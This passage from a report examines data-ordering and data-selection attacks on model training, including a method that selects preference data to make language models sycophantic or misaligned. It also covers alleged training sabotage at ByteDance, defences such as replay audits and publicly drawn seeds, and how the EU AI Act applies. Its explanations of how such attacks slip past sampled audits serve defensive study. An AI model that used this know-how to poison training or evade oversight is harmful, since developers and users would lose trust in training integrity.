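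The search would also need much more compute. Trying 300 candidates for each of 280 attack batches takes 84,000 gradient calculations, more than five times the number of updates in the ten epochs of training. If five attack batches are enough, the search needs 1,500 calculations, about as many as the updates in one epoch. Either search takes little compute for VGG16. For a large language model, each candidate could require as much compute as a training step, unless the attacker used a smaller surrogate and accepted a poorer match.

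Batch size is another obstacle. Pythia's batches hold about 1,000 sequences, 32 times as many examples as the smallest batches in the VGG16 tests, so their average gradients should vary less than a fifth as much. The white-box flag attack had already dropped from 91% to 69% when batches grew from 32 to 128. Shumailov and colleagues' search chose from 300 batches of 32, at most 9,600 examples, so it couldn't use all of CIFAR-10, although they argue that larger datasets help the attacker by offering more to choose from. A search that picked examples one by one might overcome both problems. Fine-tuning, with its smaller datasets and often smaller batches, looks like an easier target than pretraining.

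Attempts to improve language models provide good evidence that the order of training data can affect them. For *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), researchers trained models on text sorted by measures such as length and variety of vocabulary. In three cases where the model had peaked early, they shuffled the text it had seen by then and trained again. The shuffled text gave better results than random sampling from the full dataset, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The sorted text did better still, so the order helped too. *Demystifying Data Organization* also reports gains from two ordering methods across several model and dataset sizes. Neither result shows how much harm an attacker could do by reordering the data.

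### Choosing which answers a model learns from

The closest modern counterpart to batch-order backdooring involves selection without any control over order. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduced a method called Logit-Linear Selection. It works on preference data, where each item has a question $p_i$, a preferred answer $r_i^+$ and a rejected answer $r_i^-$. The attacker writes an instruction $s$ describing the trait they want, such as flattering the user, and has a language model $M$ score every item:

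$$w_i=\ln\frac{P_M(r_i^+\mid s,p_i)}{P_M(r_i^-\mid s,p_i)}-\ln\frac{P_M(r_i^+\mid p_i)}{P_M(r_i^-\mid p_i)}$$

The score is high if the instruction makes the model lean more towards the preferred answer. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the score is $\ln 3-\ln 2$, or about 0.41. According to slides from Stanford (2026), the attacker next adjusts the scores for answer length, discards negative ones and keeps a chosen fraction of the highest. The attacker then fine-tunes the target model on the remaining unaltered items, or gets somebody else to do it.

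*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) applied this method to Tulu 2.5, an existing preference dataset. Training on the selected subsets made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one that had scored the data, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals.

An attacker doesn't need access to the training pipeline. An outsider could publish the selected subset as a cleaned-up dataset, and the developer could shuffle it honestly and use every item once per epoch, so counting items during training would not reveal the attack. Comparing the subset with the full dataset would reveal the missing items, but developers filter their data all the time, so missing items alone are weak evidence of an attack. Hu, Koyejo and Potts offer a more promising check. They search for the instruction that best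 accounts for a dataset, and for these subsets they recovered instructions that described the planted trait.

The traits in these experiments have no trigger, so they aren't backdoors. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that effects of this kind amplify tendencies a model already has rather than create new ones. A model trained on internet text can already flatter people, but it has no existing tendency to misbehave in response to an arbitrary string. Whether selection alone could create that tendency is an open question.

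### Outside the laboratory

No publicly documented attacker has planted a backdoor this way outside a laboratory. Anyone with enough access to swap batches may have simpler options. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several servers train a model together without any of them seeing the data, a dishonest server could shift, enlarge or cancel gradients directly. Cancelling an example's gradient has much the same effect as leaving the example out, but a count of the training examples would still include it.

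The closest real case is the alleged sabotage at ByteDance. In October 2026, five former colleagues of the dismissed intern published a statement under their own names. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), they allege that the intern altered software to make training move in the wrong direction, doubled the size of its steps while the logs looked normal, and replaced the fixed seed for shuffling the data with the current time. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) identifies the altered component as PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which divides the data among processors.

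That component relies on every processor producing the same shuffled list from the same seed and taking its share of the positions. Suppose two processors divide four examples, and both shuffle them into the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The first takes positions one and three, which hold examples 3 and 4, and the second takes positions two and four, which hold examples 1 and 2. If the second processor instead shuffles them into the order 1, 3, 2, 4, it also gets examples 3 and 4, and neither processor trains on 1 or 2.

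With hundreds of processors shuffling independently, about 37% of the examples would drop out of each epoch and about 26% would appear more than once. Huxiu says some examples repeated dozens of times, which would take many epochs. This is batch replacement by the definition used here, but every example would still be equally likely to appear, so the expected gradient would stay correct. The model would train on noisier data without being steered towards anything. The main use of the change would be to hide other sabotage, because engineers could no longer replay a failed run with the same data to find out what went wrong.

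The allegations remain disputed. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that all three witnesses it checked had been interns at ByteDance, which supports the statement's authorship but not its technical claims. The former intern says the interference consisted of stopping one colleague's jobs about five times over ten days, and denies touching anyone else's experiments. A court of first instance ordered the former intern to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and ByteDance has appealed.

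## What evidence an attack leaves and how training can be checked

Many defences examine the training data or the finished model. This can catch many poisoned examples and backdoors, but it reveals almost nothing about the order in which the examples were used in training. Checking the order usually means examining the training process.

### Checking the data

Provenance records list each example's source and collection date. Together with cryptographic hashes, they let a developer detect that a picture has changed, for instance after the domain hosting it lapsed and got a new owner. They don't help against an example that an attacker poisoned before the maintainer calculated its hash, or against a reordering attack, which leaves the stored files intact.

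Outlier tests look for poisoned examples among files that match their hashes. One well-known test, spectral signatures, uses a model trained on the suspect data. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on pictures of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The network learns to respond to the sticker, so its last-layer activations (the numbers from which it picks a label) differ from those for real speed-limit signs, and differ in a similar way each time. The developer takes all the pictures labelled "speed limit" and finds the direction $v$ in which their activations vary most. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for picture $i$ and $\bar a$ is the average list, the picture's score is

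$$\big(v\cdot(a_i-\bar a)\big)^2$$

The developer discards the highest-scoring pictures in each class and retrains the model on the rest.

Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors at once, and this test was the best of the existing defences against them on CIFAR-10. It discarded 15% of the data, yet three of the backdoors still worked almost every time, and it failed on a set of traffic signs. Some attackers also design their poisoned examples so that the activations don't stand out. In a data ordering attack, every example is genuine, so the test can only discard unusual photographs that nobody has tampered with.

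### Checking the finished model

Neural Cleanse checks a finished model for backdoors using only the model and a small set of correctly labelled pictures. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. Making the model label any photograph "ship" normally takes a large change, but if the model has a backdoor for that label, adding the small trigger is enough. Suppose the change covers 100 pixels in the median class, and classes typically differ from that by 20. A class that needs only 20 pixels is four typical deviations below the median, twice the usual threshold for suspicion.

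Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small and that few classes have one. Alex and colleagues explain that if attackers target many classes, the median falls and no class looks unusual. The method also missed half of the backdoored models when Jia and colleagues cut the learning rate on poisoned data to a hundredth of the normal rate. It might also miss the backdoors that Shumailov and colleagues planted with unaltered examples, since those triggers affected 30% of the picture. A data ordering attack that only makes the model less accurate or less fair leaves no trigger to find.

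### Repeating parts of a run on other servers

Jia and colleagues check the training process instead. In their method, the customer picks one cloud provider to carry out the whole run and divides the run into stretches of, say, 2,000 updates. For some randomly chosen stretches, the customer also sends the same starting parameters and instructions to other providers, then compares the resulting models.

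Honest servers return slightly different models because they shuffle the data differently and their hardware rounds numbers differently. These differences should all be about the same size, while a model with a backdoor should be further from the others. The customer measures the distance between every pair of models and assumes that the tightest cluster of distances comes from the honest pairs. A statistical test then checks whether the main provider's distances fit that cluster. An attacker can keep a backdoored model's parameters close to the starting point by training slowly, so the customer measures distance by how the models respond to partly masked pictures.

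In the main tests, eight of the 16 servers were honest and each of the other eight planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with varied settings, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious servers, and its one error was to flag an honest server. The abstract mistakenly gives 99.6% as the share of malicious servers identified.

The method assumes that malicious servers don't collude and that each uses its own backdoor. Otherwise their models could also form a tight cluster, which the customer could mistake for the honest group if there were as many malicious servers as honest ones. The standard version needed at least six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy. A variant worked with five servers in total, though the researchers call its threshold arbitrary. The distance measure works only for classifiers, so the method can't yet check models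 that generate text.

Checking $m$ stretches of $k$ updates on $n-1$ extra servers requires $m\,k\,(n-1)$ extra updates. Repeating a tenth of a run on 15 extra servers takes as much computation as one and a half more training runs. If the attacker plants the backdoor in a single update, the customer still has only a one in ten chance of checking the stretch that contains it.

Jia and colleagues write in a footnote that a data ordering attack would stand out too, because its updates differ from those of randomly drawn batches, but they did not test this. They are probably right about a crude attack that groups the hardest pictures together. A subtle attack could fall within the variation the method has to tolerate, since the honest servers used different seeds and so trained on the data in different orders. A server that tried many ordinary shuffles and kept the most harmful one would be very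 hard to tell from an honest one.

### Traces of the order in a finished model

An auditor who arrives after training may have only the finished model. Training order leaves a faint trace in language models, because they tend to memorize recent text better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this trace in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to test whether one model derives from another. They took up to a million short passages from a model's training data, measured the probability the model gave each one, and checked whether passages from later in training tended to get higher probabilities.

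The correlation was usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with a million passages chance alone produces correlations of only about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is very strong evidence. The test also exposed an error in the documentation of a widely studied Pythia model. Its developers said they had trained it on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the trace matched the order of the version that still had them. A match that strong would occur by chance with a probability of about $10^{-60}$.

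The auditor must start with a suspected order, because the trace is too weak to reconstruct an unknown one. With a correlation of 0.01, guessing that whichever of two passages the model assigns a higher probability came later would be right about 50.3% of the time. The test could show that a developer's claimed order is wrong for the run as a whole, but a few rearranged batches would barely change the correlation.

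### Order logs and replay

An auditor can establish the exact order of the training examples only if somebody recorded it during training. A developer can do this by logging which examples went into each batch. One reader commenting on *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* called a changed order "nigh impossible to find in retrospect even if you have extremely detailed logs", which may be true of logs that contain only losses and accuracy. A log that stores a 4-byte number for each of 50,000 images takes 200 kB per epoch, or 20 MB for 100 epochs. A log of a billion documents at 8 bytes each takes 8 GB, which fits on a memory stick. A random seed takes only a few bytes, and is enough if the auditor also has the data and the exact shuffling code.

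An auditor can search such a log for batches that a fair shuffle would almost never produce. With ten equally common classes, the probability that 32 randomly drawn examples all belong to the same class is about $10^{-31}$, so a batch containing only ships didn't come from a fair shuffle. Another reader suggested comparing simple statistics from batch to batch.

But whoever changed the order may also have falsified the log. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that lists the documents in every batch and makes later edits detectable, but the ledger doesn't prove that anyone trained the model on those batches. To check that, the auditor needs checkpoints, which are copies of the state of training saved at intervals. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains on the batches in the log and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains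 that, for this to work, a checkpoint must contain the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the current position in the data, as well as the model's parameters.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined replay with cheaper tests in what they call proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor retrains some of the segments between checkpoints. Suppose a segment starts at checkpoint $W_{i-1}$ and ends at $W_i$, and the auditor's retraining ends at $\hat W_i$. The error is

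$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\big)}$$

The error is the gap between the two results divided by the distance the parameters moved. If the parameters moved 10 units and the results are 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if hardware differences alone could explain an error of that size.

Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues also use a memorisation test. A language model's loss on a piece of text usually falls most, compared with its loss on unseen text, just after the model trains on it. The auditor measures this fall for 1% of the examples in each segment. Clearly more than half of them should show a larger fall than the median for the dataset if the claimed order is true, but only about half should if it is false. Calculating a loss takes about a third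 as much computation as a training step, so these tests add only about 1.3% to the computation for the run.

The memorisation test can't check the order very precisely, because it shows whether an example belongs to the right segment, which in the main experiments was 1,000 updates long, but not where in the segment it appeared. To detect batches rearranged within a segment, the auditor has to retrain that segment. The test also misses undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Retraining can reveal undeclared data, but only in the segments the auditor picks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect small additions or planted backdoors, and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would be a very small addition.

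### Rounding errors and exact replay

Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, and the small differences build up over many updates. An auditor therefore has to accept some error, and Xia and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide a series of small changes within that allowance.

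*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer supply extra information that lets the auditor cancel out the differences that hardware causes between runs. The auditor retrains the whole model, and if the results disagree, a binary search finds the update where the two runs diverged. It compares the runs at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For 100,000 updates, that takes about 17 comparisons.

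Xia and colleagues have the auditor use the same type of processor and software as the trainer, with slower settings that make every calculation repeatable. They replayed 2,100 fine-tuning updates on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Recording a run this way slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text sequences.

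Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and trained a whole language model so that anyone can replay any update exactly on ordinary hardware with any make of processor. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also has its own random number generator, because different processors can produce different numbers from the same seed. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the lists of files, not on how many processors share the work. The team published a hash for every update and a checkpoint every 100 updates. Swapping even two batches would change the hashes, so an auditor can check the exact order of the batches.

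The main drawback is that the run took about five times the resources of ordinary optimised training. It also had roughly 85,000 updates, too many to replay on one machine, so the plan is for many volunteers to check a few each.

### Why short attacks are hard to catch

Most auditors will replay only a sample of training updates. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the data and parameters at every update and replays a random 1% of updates. This made training at most 1.19 times slower for a model with 2 billion parameters. In tests, the method detected added, removed and substituted data, whereas the memorisation test misses additions. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the scrambled program that signs the records.

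If an auditor replays each update with probability $p$ and the attacker has altered $k$ updates, the chance of catching at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Altered updates | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore much better at finding tampering spread over a run than at finding a short attack. Shumailov and colleagues often needed only three to five batches to plant a backdoor. An attacker who altered five updates and falsified the records would escape a random check of 1% of updates about 95% of the time.

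Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching an altered update by concentrating checks on updates with unusual changes in loss or parameters. They altered five of 200 updates and calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of examining at least one of the five. Purely random checking required 74 checks. Their method required only 19 when the altered updates used a fourfold learning rate, but 92 in two of three runs when the altered updates were skipped, because skipped updates mostly didn't look unusual.

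The trainer must also submit the records before learning which updates the auditor will check, or they could cheat on the rest. *ReplayAudit* and *OVIG* (2026) both propose sealing the records first, then using public randomness to choose the checks.

### A truthful log of a chosen seed

Replay can confirm that a run followed its log, but not that the order in the log was chosen fairly. One example is the one-line software patch, imagined in the blog comments, that fixes the random seed. Its contributor could have tried 1,000 seeds and picked 56789 for its effect on the model. The hashes would match, the log would be accurate, the replay would succeed, and the batches would look random because they came from a real shuffle. An auditor might even welcome the patch, since a fixed seed makes replay possible.

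If outcomes across seeds follow a bell curve, an attacker who picks the best of 1,000 seeds will get a result that is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. Trying more seeds brings diminishing returns. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations out, and the best of a million about 4.9.

The speech recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If the error rates for Black speakers across its six seeds follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points, and the worst of 1,000 seeds would have an error rate about 6 points above the average. Six runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that picking a seed could do real harm.

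Another commenter suggested taking an unpredictable seed from the operating system. That would defeat the patch, because the patch's author couldn't know the data order in advance. But an insider could still repeat the training until a seed gave the result they wanted, and no one could replay the run unless the seed was recorded.

### Drawing the seed in public

Choi and colleagues make the seed depend on the data. If $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the training examples and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, the seed is

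$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $\circ$ means joining the codes end to end. Changing a single bit of one example produces a completely different order, so an attacker can't design examples to suit an order they already know. But $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, so that they can run experiments with different seeds. It leaves about 4.3 billion seeds to pick from.

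Removing that number wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could still get a new order by adding a space to one document. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns checks on models already in use, makes the general point that a commitment stops people from changing their choice later but not from trying many choices beforehand.

The remedy is to commit to the data first and draw the seed from public randomness afterwards:

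1. The developer fixes the data, code and settings, and publishes a hash $C$ of them all. They also name a future output of a randomness beacon, a public service that releases random numbers on a schedule.
2. The beacon releases its number, $R$.
3. The developer calculates the seed $H(C\circ R)$ and trains with it.
4. An auditor recalculates the seed, compares the resulting order with the log and replays some of the updates.

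The patch's author now gains nothing from trying 1,000 seeds, because the real seed isn't drawn until the code is final. If the line that sets the seed to 56789 remains in the code, the data order won't match the order produced by the publicly drawn seed.

Other fields already use this idea. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) lists an internet standard for picking committee members from a pool published in advance, and a proposal to use NIST's beacon for election audits. In *OVIG*, the public draw decides only which parts of the run to check, not the order of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer, since it publishes a commitment to the dataset and a seed that lets anyone recalculate which examples the sampler should have picked. But publishing a seed doesn't prove that nobody chose it for its effect, so the draw has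 to come after the commitment.

A dishonest developer could still register a run, train the model, discard it if they disliked the result and register another. After 1,000 registrations, they would again have 1,000 seeds to choose from. A public register of every commitment would make this visible, and *Seal, Then Sample* suggests rejecting duplicates and tying each retry to the original request. Developers also abandon runs for ordinary reasons, such as bugs and crashes, so the auditor would have to ask why each run was abandoned. After a crash, the developer could avoid a new draw by restarting from a checkpoint with the original seed.

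Public draws don't suit every kind of training. A developer who uses curriculum learning can commit to the rule for ordering the data and let the seed determine the rest. Reinforcement learning is harder because much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it.

A fair shuffle also doesn't make bad data safe. Xia and colleagues leave harmful data out of scope if the trainer has properly committed to it, because a replay would only confirm that the model learned from it. A developer could commit to a dataset of genuine examples that somebody had selected to make the model flatter its users, and the hashes, logs, replay and public draw would all be valid.

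## What the EU AI Act requires, tested on hard cases

Order logs, replays and public draws all take resources, so many developers will use them only if they have to. In the EU, the law most likely to require such checks is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Its security duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Most of these duties cover only high-risk AI systems, such as those that judge people's creditworthiness or decide university admissions, and they don't start to apply until December 2027. The Act regulates how well the provider has to guard against attackers, but not the attackers themselves, whom other laws may punish.

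### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted text

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act included a short cybersecurity rule in Article 15(4). The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments, reproduces the proposal. The adopted rule is Article 15(5), and the European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text.

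| | Proposal, April 2021 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker tries to alter | use or performance | use, outputs or performance |
| What the provider's measures must do | prevent and control for attacks | prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks |
| Attacks on the training data set | data poisoning | data poisoning |
| Attacks on pre-trained components | not named | model poisoning |
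| Deceptive inputs | adversarial examples | adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Attacks that extract information | not named | confidentiality attacks |
| Defects | model flaws | model flaws |
| Order or sampling of the training data | not named | not named |

The word "outputs" helps the Act cover backdoors. A backdoored model performs normally on clean inputs, so under the 2021 wording a provider could have argued that nobody had altered its performance. The longer list of verbs also matters, because a provider who filters the training data and never tests the finished model has done something to prevent poisoning but little to detect it.

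Neither version mentions the order in which a model sees its examples, how the training program samples them, or the random seed.

### A general duty and an open list

Article 15(5) begins by requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit "system vulnerabilities" to try to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. This general duty does not specify a technique, so it covers any attack that meets these conditions.

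The Act names data poisoning and other attacks two sentences later, where it says that technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities "shall include, where appropriate" measures against them. Lawyers normally read a list introduced by "include" as open to items it doesn't name. When the Act's drafters wanted a closed list, they used different words, as in Article 5, where "the following AI practices shall be prohibited". If the list of attacks were complete, the general duty would also add little. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also calls the list non-exhaustive, and adds that parts of an AI system that the list doesn't mention may have their own AI-specific vulnerabilities.

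"Where appropriate" lets providers omit measures on the list that don't apply to them. For example, a provider who trains a model from scratch uses no pre-trained components, so it needs no measures to protect them.

Two arguments support a narrower reading. First, legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list, which suggests they thought naming an attack made a difference. But naming an attack is useful even in an open list, because it tells providers and the writers of technical standards where to start. Second, a provider facing a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover could argue that it's unfair to punish it for missing an attack the law doesn't name, but that is a better reason to reduce the fine than to remove the duty.

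A successful attack also doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. Nolte and colleagues note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors under Article 15(4), but only "resilient" against attackers, whom a provider controls less. Measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, take account of the state of the art, and leave only an acceptable risk. For data ordering, a regulator could reasonably expect a provider to keep a 20 MB log of the batches, but would struggle to justify requiring exact replay if it multiplies the cost of training by five.

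### What the recitals add

A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law. It isn't strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice gives recitals great weight. Recital 76 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide, says attackers can target training data sets or trained models, or "exploit vulnerabilities in the AI system's digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure". It says providers should take suitable measures with that infrastructure in mind.

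That description fits the software and storage from which Shumailov and colleagues say an ordering attack could run. Recital 76 is the best evidence in the Act that its cybersecurity duty covers the software that handles the data as well as the data itself.

### Data governance under Article 10

Article 10 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as agreed by Parliament and the Council, requires providers to train, validate and test high-risk systems on data sets that meet quality criteria, whether or not anyone is attacking them. It lists eight matters that data governance must cover "in particular", including design choices, where the data came from, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and possible biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find, a duty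 the 2021 proposal did not include.

Article 10(3) requires the data sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). They must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The proposal would have required error-free and complete data without that qualification, a standard no large dataset could meet.

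These criteria apply to data sets, and reordering a data set doesn't make it less representative or introduce errors. Article 17 is more relevant to reordering. It requires providers to have a quality management system with procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and filtering data, and for "any other operation regarding the data" performed before the system goes on sale. That includes shuffling and batching, so a provider with no procedure for them would have a gap in its quality management even if nobody attacked, though Article 17 doesn't prescribe what the procedure should be.

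### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to test the model by attacking it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned took about $2\times10^{22}$ calculations to train, or one five-hundredth of the threshold. The provider of a general-purpose model below the threshold normally has no cybersecurity duty under these rules, although a provider that builds a high-risk system on the model must meet Article 15.

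Article 55 doesn't list specific attacks. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft, most of which concern a finished model being leaked or misused. It doesn't mention poisoning or reordering, but it does suggest securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", which would protect against both. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the attacks named in Article 15. That seems sensible, since it would be odd to require protection from poisoning for a bank's credit model but not for the most powerful language models.

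They are less sure how much protection Article 55 requires. It requires an "adequate" level, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one, and in English "adequate" can mean merely good enough. But Recital 115 uses both words in one sentence, and the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both. All language versions of EU law are equally authentic, so the difference is probably an accident of English drafting.

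Nolte and colleagues also found that Article 55 contains no robustness duty. Under that article, the provider of a large language model must guard against someone who deliberately manipulates the shuffling of training data, but has no explicit duty to address shuffling errors caused by a bug.

### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in 2026 but left Articles 15 and 55 unchanged. In Article 10, it updated some cross-references and moved the permission to use sensitive personal data for bias checks to a new Article 4a. It kept the wording of the duties on governance, representativeness and bias in Article 10(2) to (4). The amendment added no mention of data order or sampling, but because its purpose was to simplify the Act, that omission is weak evidence of what Article 15 already covers.

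A new Article 42(3) covers products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. If they meet certain conditions in that law, they count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, this repeats an existing rule, which applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers those requirements. Recital 77 of the AI Act, also in Mishcon de Reya's guide, adds that the risk assessment should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour. A manufacturer who ignored poisoning therefore shouldn't be able to use Article 42(3) to get around the poisoning rules.

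### Whole systems or separate parts

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre interpreted the cybersecurity rule in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), while the rule was still a proposal. It concluded that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its internal components. The provider should assess the security risks of the whole design and combine ordinary security practice with AI-specific controls. The Centre accepts that methods for securing models have limits, but says a system can still comply if other measures make up for them. Some systems built on new techniques might be unable to comply without extra safeguards.

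Nolte and colleagues read the adopted text differently. They argue that a provider must assess training data, pre-trained components, models and inputs individually and then combine the results, because Article 15(5) lists them separately.

If a car's sign-reading model might have a backdoor, the manufacturer could, on the research centre's reading, rely on a map of known stop signs to catch the model's mistakes. On Nolte and colleagues' reading, the manufacturer would first have to assess the training data and the model separately. The two readings may differ less in practice, since nobody can assess a whole system's risks without looking at its parts, and combining the separate results presumably lets a strong part compensate for a weak one. The wording supports the research centre's reading on whether a system complies, because the duty is on "systems", and supports Nolte and colleagues'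 reading on what a provider has to examine.

Under both readings, it is unclear whether the Act covers ordering attacks. The shuffling code isn't a component of the product, because the provider runs it during training and doesn't ship it.

### Five cases

The table applies Articles 15(5) and 10 to five kinds of interference with a high-risk system.

| Case | Unauthorised third party? | Named attack? | Does Article 10 help? |
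|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider adds examples | Yes | Yes, data poisoning | Often |
| An attacker tampers with a downloaded model | Yes | Yes, model poisoning | Little |
| An outsider alters the shuffling code | Yes | Probably not | Little |
| A cloud trainer repeats and omits examples | Probably | Arguably data poisoning | Probably |
| The provider picks a discriminatory order | No | No | Uncertain |

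#### An outsider adds examples

Suppose an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces its images with pictures of stop signs that carry a yellow sticker, hoping that a car manufacturer will train on them. The attacker may publish what they like on their own domain, but the manufacturer never authorised them to change the car's behaviour. They are trying to alter the car's outputs by exploiting the delay between when an image list is compiled and when the images are downloaded. This is data poisoning, which both versions of Article 15 name. If the pictures are also mislabelled, they count against the manufacturer under Article 10(3).

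The Act covers attacks "trying to manipulate" the data, so purpose matters, as it did with Nightshade and the crawler mazes. But a provider doesn't need to tell deliberate poison from accidental errors, because the robustness duty in Article 15(4) covers accidental errors.

#### An attacker tampers with a downloaded model

Suppose a provider downloads a traffic-sign network with a backdoor that partly survives retraining, like the one Gu and colleagues built. Under the 2021 proposal, a regulator would have had to treat the backdoor as a "model flaw" or rely on the general duty. The adopted text explicitly covers the backdoor because the network is a pre-trained component used in training.

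How the attacker planted the backdoor shouldn't matter. If they chose batches of unaltered examples while somebody else was training the network, they still manipulated what became the customer's pre-trained component. The Act therefore names this ordering attack when a provider downloads the resulting network, but probably not when the attack disrupts the provider's own training.

Fendley and colleagues use "model poisoning" for any change to the training procedure, which would include reordering, but in the Act it applies only to pre-trained components "used in training". If a provider installs a downloaded model without training it further, the model isn't "used in training", so a tampered copy would again come under model flaws or the general duty. "Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as any flaw that lets somebody exploit an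 AI-specific vulnerability, and a backdoor fits that definition well.

Article 25(4) requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models. But anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless it is a general-purpose model, so a provider who downloads an open-source sign-reading network can't count on its developers for help.

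#### An outsider alters the shuffling code

Suppose an attacker breaks into a software library and changes its shuffling routine so that it groups a credit-scoring model's hardest training examples into a few batches. The attacker is an unauthorised third party and is trying to alter the model's performance.

A weakness in the shuffling code can count as a "system vulnerability" under Article 15. The provider might object that the code was never part of the system, but that argument would also exclude data poisoning, which Article 15 names even though it happens before the system exists. Article 15(1) also requires providers to design and develop their systems for security, and the recital's reference to digital assets and infrastructure supports the same reading.

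Nolte and colleagues test whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by asking whether it would disappear if a program with human-written rules replaced the AI model. Such a program isn't trained, so nobody could damage it by reordering training examples. Sensitivity to data order is therefore an AI-specific vulnerability by this test, although the break-in that let the attacker exploit it is an ordinary one.

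Whether this is also a named attack depends on what it means to manipulate a "training data set". The bracketed term "data poisoning" suggests changing the contents, and Vassilev and colleagues define it as inserting or modifying samples, although in everyday English you can manipulate a pack of cards by stacking it, without changing a card. A regulator would do better to rely on the general duty than to stretch the meaning of "manipulate" to cover this case.

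Proving that the model is defective would be harder. Article 15(1) requires "consistent" performance, but Nolte and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define the term and that performance varies between training runs, partly because of how the program samples its data. An attacker who kept performance within the range that ordinary random seeds produce, as in Ginjala and colleagues' speech models, would leave a model that looks no worse than one trained on randomly shuffled data.

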